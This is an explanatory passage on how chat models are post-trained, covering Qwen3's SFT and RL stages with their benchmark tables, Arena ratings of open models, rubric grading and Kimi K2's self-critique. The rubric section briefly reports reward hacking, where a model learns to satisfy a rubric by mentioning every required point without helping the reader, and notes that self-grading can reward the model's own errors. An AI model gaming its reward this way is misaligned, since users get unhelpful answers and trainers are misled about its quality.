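Alibaba followed a similar order for the larger models in its Qwen3 family, which can reason at length before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer directly. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a short round of SFT on reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning on just 3,995 checkable problems. A second round of SFT, called thinking mode fusion, added the direct mode. General reinforcement learning came last and covered more than 20 kinds of task.

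The general stage used three sources of reward. Programs checked formats and explicit instructions. For some other prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each answer against a reference answer. For open-ended requests, Alibaba used a reward model it had trained on human preference data. Only this reward model makes the stage a preference stage in the usual sense.

The table gives Qwen3-32B's scores. CounterFactQA asks questions with false premises, and ToolUse tests whether the model calls outside tools correctly. Both are Alibaba's own tests.

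| Test | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Thinking, after mode fusion | Thinking, after general RL | Direct, after mode fusion | Direct, after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| LiveBench | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
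| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

General reinforcement learning helped most with tool use, where the thinking mode gained 15 points. The thinking mode's Arena-Hard score rose by 4.4 points, which equals about 100 points on Arena's scale because the score was already near the top. This can't all be attributed to the reward model, since training to follow instructions and formats could also make an answer more attractive to a judge.

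In thinking mode, mathematics and coding scores fell slightly. The AIME score dropped 2.4 points over the last two stages, but 1.9 of those points were lost in mode fusion, which is SFT. The LiveCodeBench score dropped 1.2 points in mode fusion and 1.5 in general reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and they accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

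The model already scored 86.8% on Arena-Hard before general reinforcement learning. The first round of SFT may explain some of that score, because it used answers generated by Alibaba's earlier reasoning model QwQ-32B, which scores 89.5%.

Imitating a reasoning model doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an older pretrained model from Alibaba, on the same 800,000 examples used for Dev3. The result scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 18.8%. But on Arena-Hard, DeepSeek's version scored lower than Alibaba's, 60.8% to 74.5%. The reasoning examples came from a stage of R1's training before any preference rewards were used, so they contained less of the style that judges favour.

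Qwen3-32B also beats R1 on Arena-Hard in both of its modes, but public voters on Arena prefer R1. Qwen3-32B has 1,347 ± 9 points there, 51 fewer than R1, so it should win 43% of votes between the two.

### Better at mathematics, lower on Arena

Two cases on Arena suggest that visitors may not reward a model for getting better at checkable tasks, and may even rate it lower.

The largest of the original Qwen3 models appears there twice, with 1,402 ± 5 points in direct mode and 1,375 ± 5 in what is presumably the default thinking mode. Both entries use the same weights, but at those ratings visitors would be expected to prefer the direct answers in 54% of votes. In Alibaba's tests, the thinking mode scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 and the direct mode 40.1%. Visitors may dislike waiting, and many of their prompts don't need long reasoning. The two modes of DeepSeek-V3.2 are within 2 points of each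 other, so not every model shows this gap.

Comparing Olmo 3 Think with Olmo 3.1 Think comes closer to testing a single training stage, because Olmo 3.1 Think is the same 32-billion-parameter model after longer reinforcement learning. The longer run improved most of its benchmark scores but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score. On Arena, the original scores 1,306 ± 8 points and the extended version 1,286 ± 7. That is a drop of 20 points, with a margin of error of about 11 if the two errors are independent.

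Here the AI judge and the public both rated the model lower after the extra training. That training also used an AI judge to score answers to general chat prompts, so checkable rewards may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, the result shows that a developer can improve a model on most benchmarks while making it do worse on Arena.

### Grading against written rubrics

Many user requests have no single correct answer that a program could check. A newer form of AI feedback handles these with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Lambert's textbook reproduces a prompt for generating a rubric with a language model. Each criterion must test one thing, make sense on its own and not overlap with the others, and each gets a weight from 1 to 10.

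Suppose a landlord asks for a notice telling tenants that the lift will be out of service. The rubric might give a weight of 10 to stating the date and hours, 7 to naming someone who can help tenants with limited mobility, and 3 to staying under 100 words. If the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, a short notice that states the date and hours but names no contact earns 13 out of 20, or 0.65.

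A rubric sets out the reasons for a judgement in advance, which a preference label does not. If no criterion mentions bullet points, adding them should not raise the score, though the grader may still favour them. Constitutional AI also used written principles, but it drew on the same 16 for every prompt, whereas a rubric can be written for a single request.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. An engineer's notes, *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), describe two kinds of reward in its training. Mathematics, code and logic puzzles had pass-or-fail checks. For creative writing and other subjective tasks, the model acted as its own critic, comparing its answers in pairs according to internal rubrics. Training also refined the critic in a closed loop.

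As in Google's direct RLAIF experiment, the judge scores the model's current answers, so outdated comparisons are less of a problem. But a model that grades its own answers can miss its own errors. If it has learned a false date, it can give an answer with that date full marks for accuracy.

Rubrics are also vulnerable to the reward hacking that limited R1's preference training. Guo and colleagues warn that any reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and they name writing as a task where a dependable reward is hard to build. A model trained to satisfy a rubric can learn to mention every required point without helping the reader.

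Moonshot's July 2025 model scores 1,418 ± 5 points on Arena, 20 more than R1. Arena votes compare whole models, so they can't isolate how much self-critique contributed to that lead.

### Open models on Arena in November 2026

On 18 November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the highest-rated open model on Arena, with 1,487 ± 4 points from 41,402 votes. The overall leader, a Google model, had 1,526 ± 10. Given the 39-point gap, Kimi K3 should win about 44% of votes between the two.

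The table lists the best open model from several developers, going by the licences in Arena's table of 18 November.

| Developer | Rating of its best open model | Expected win rate against the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,487 ± 4 | 44% |
| Z.ai | 1,482 ± 5 | 44% |
| Xiaomi | 1,480 ± 9 | 43% |
| DeepSeek | 1,475 ± 6 | 43% |
| Google | 1,452 ± 7 | 40% |
| Alibaba | 1,441 ± 3 | 38% |
| NVIDIA | 1,426 ± 7 | 36% |
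| Meta | 1,425 ± 10 | 36% |
| Allen Institute | 1,329 ± 6 | 24% |

Chinese companies hold the first four places among open models. Kimi K3 ranks 20th overall, behind 19 closed models from Google, Meta and Anthropic, but its rating is consistent with any rank from 11th to 32nd. It is level with OpenAI's highest-rated model (1,485 ± 4) and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,485 ± 10).

R1, which once shared first place, now ranks 170th. Its weights have not changed since January 2025, but developers have released many stronger models. Kimi K3 should win 63% of votes against R1.

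### Why the rank can't be split by stage

Kimi K3's 89-point lead over R1 doesn't show how much preference training adds, because the two models differ in too many other ways. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active at a time, which is about four times R1's total and nearly three times its active number. It also reports that changes to the architecture, training and data made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2.

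Size alone is a poor guide to rank. Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, is 54 points ahead of R1 and 26 ahead of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion. These models differ in both pretraining data and post-training.

A single pretraining choice can change a model's text scores. In an experiment in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot kept the total amounts of image and text data fixed and changed when the images entered training and how densely they appeared. Including a small share of images from the start gave scores of 45.5 on text knowledge and 58.5 on text reasoning, while including a large share near the end gave 43.1 and 57.8. A developer who made this change and also improved the preference stage could not tell from an Arena rating which had helped.

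Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from larger ones instead of putting them through all four stages. The small models first imitated answers from larger Qwen3 models. Each small model then wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the larger model's. In a test on mathematics and code with the 8-billion-parameter model, this second step took 1,800 chip-hours and raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 chip-hours and reached 67.6%.

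The released 8-billion-parameter model scores 85.8% on Arena-Hard in thinking mode. It had no preference stage of its own, but it learned from models that did, much as Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT. Its score is therefore not evidence of what training without preferences can achieve.

Preferences can even enter during pretraining. According to the supplement, some web pages in DeepSeek-V3 Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek had not added them on purpose. R1-Zero is therefore not a perfect example of a model without preference data either.

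Measuring what each training stage adds to a model's leaderboard standing would require public votes on the versions before and after that stage, but most developers release only the finished chat model, sometimes with the pretrained model. DeepSeek published scores for the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 but released only R1-Zero, R1 and smaller distilled models. Arena rates R1 but not Dev3, so its votes can't show how much the last 1,700 training steps contributed to R1's place at the top.
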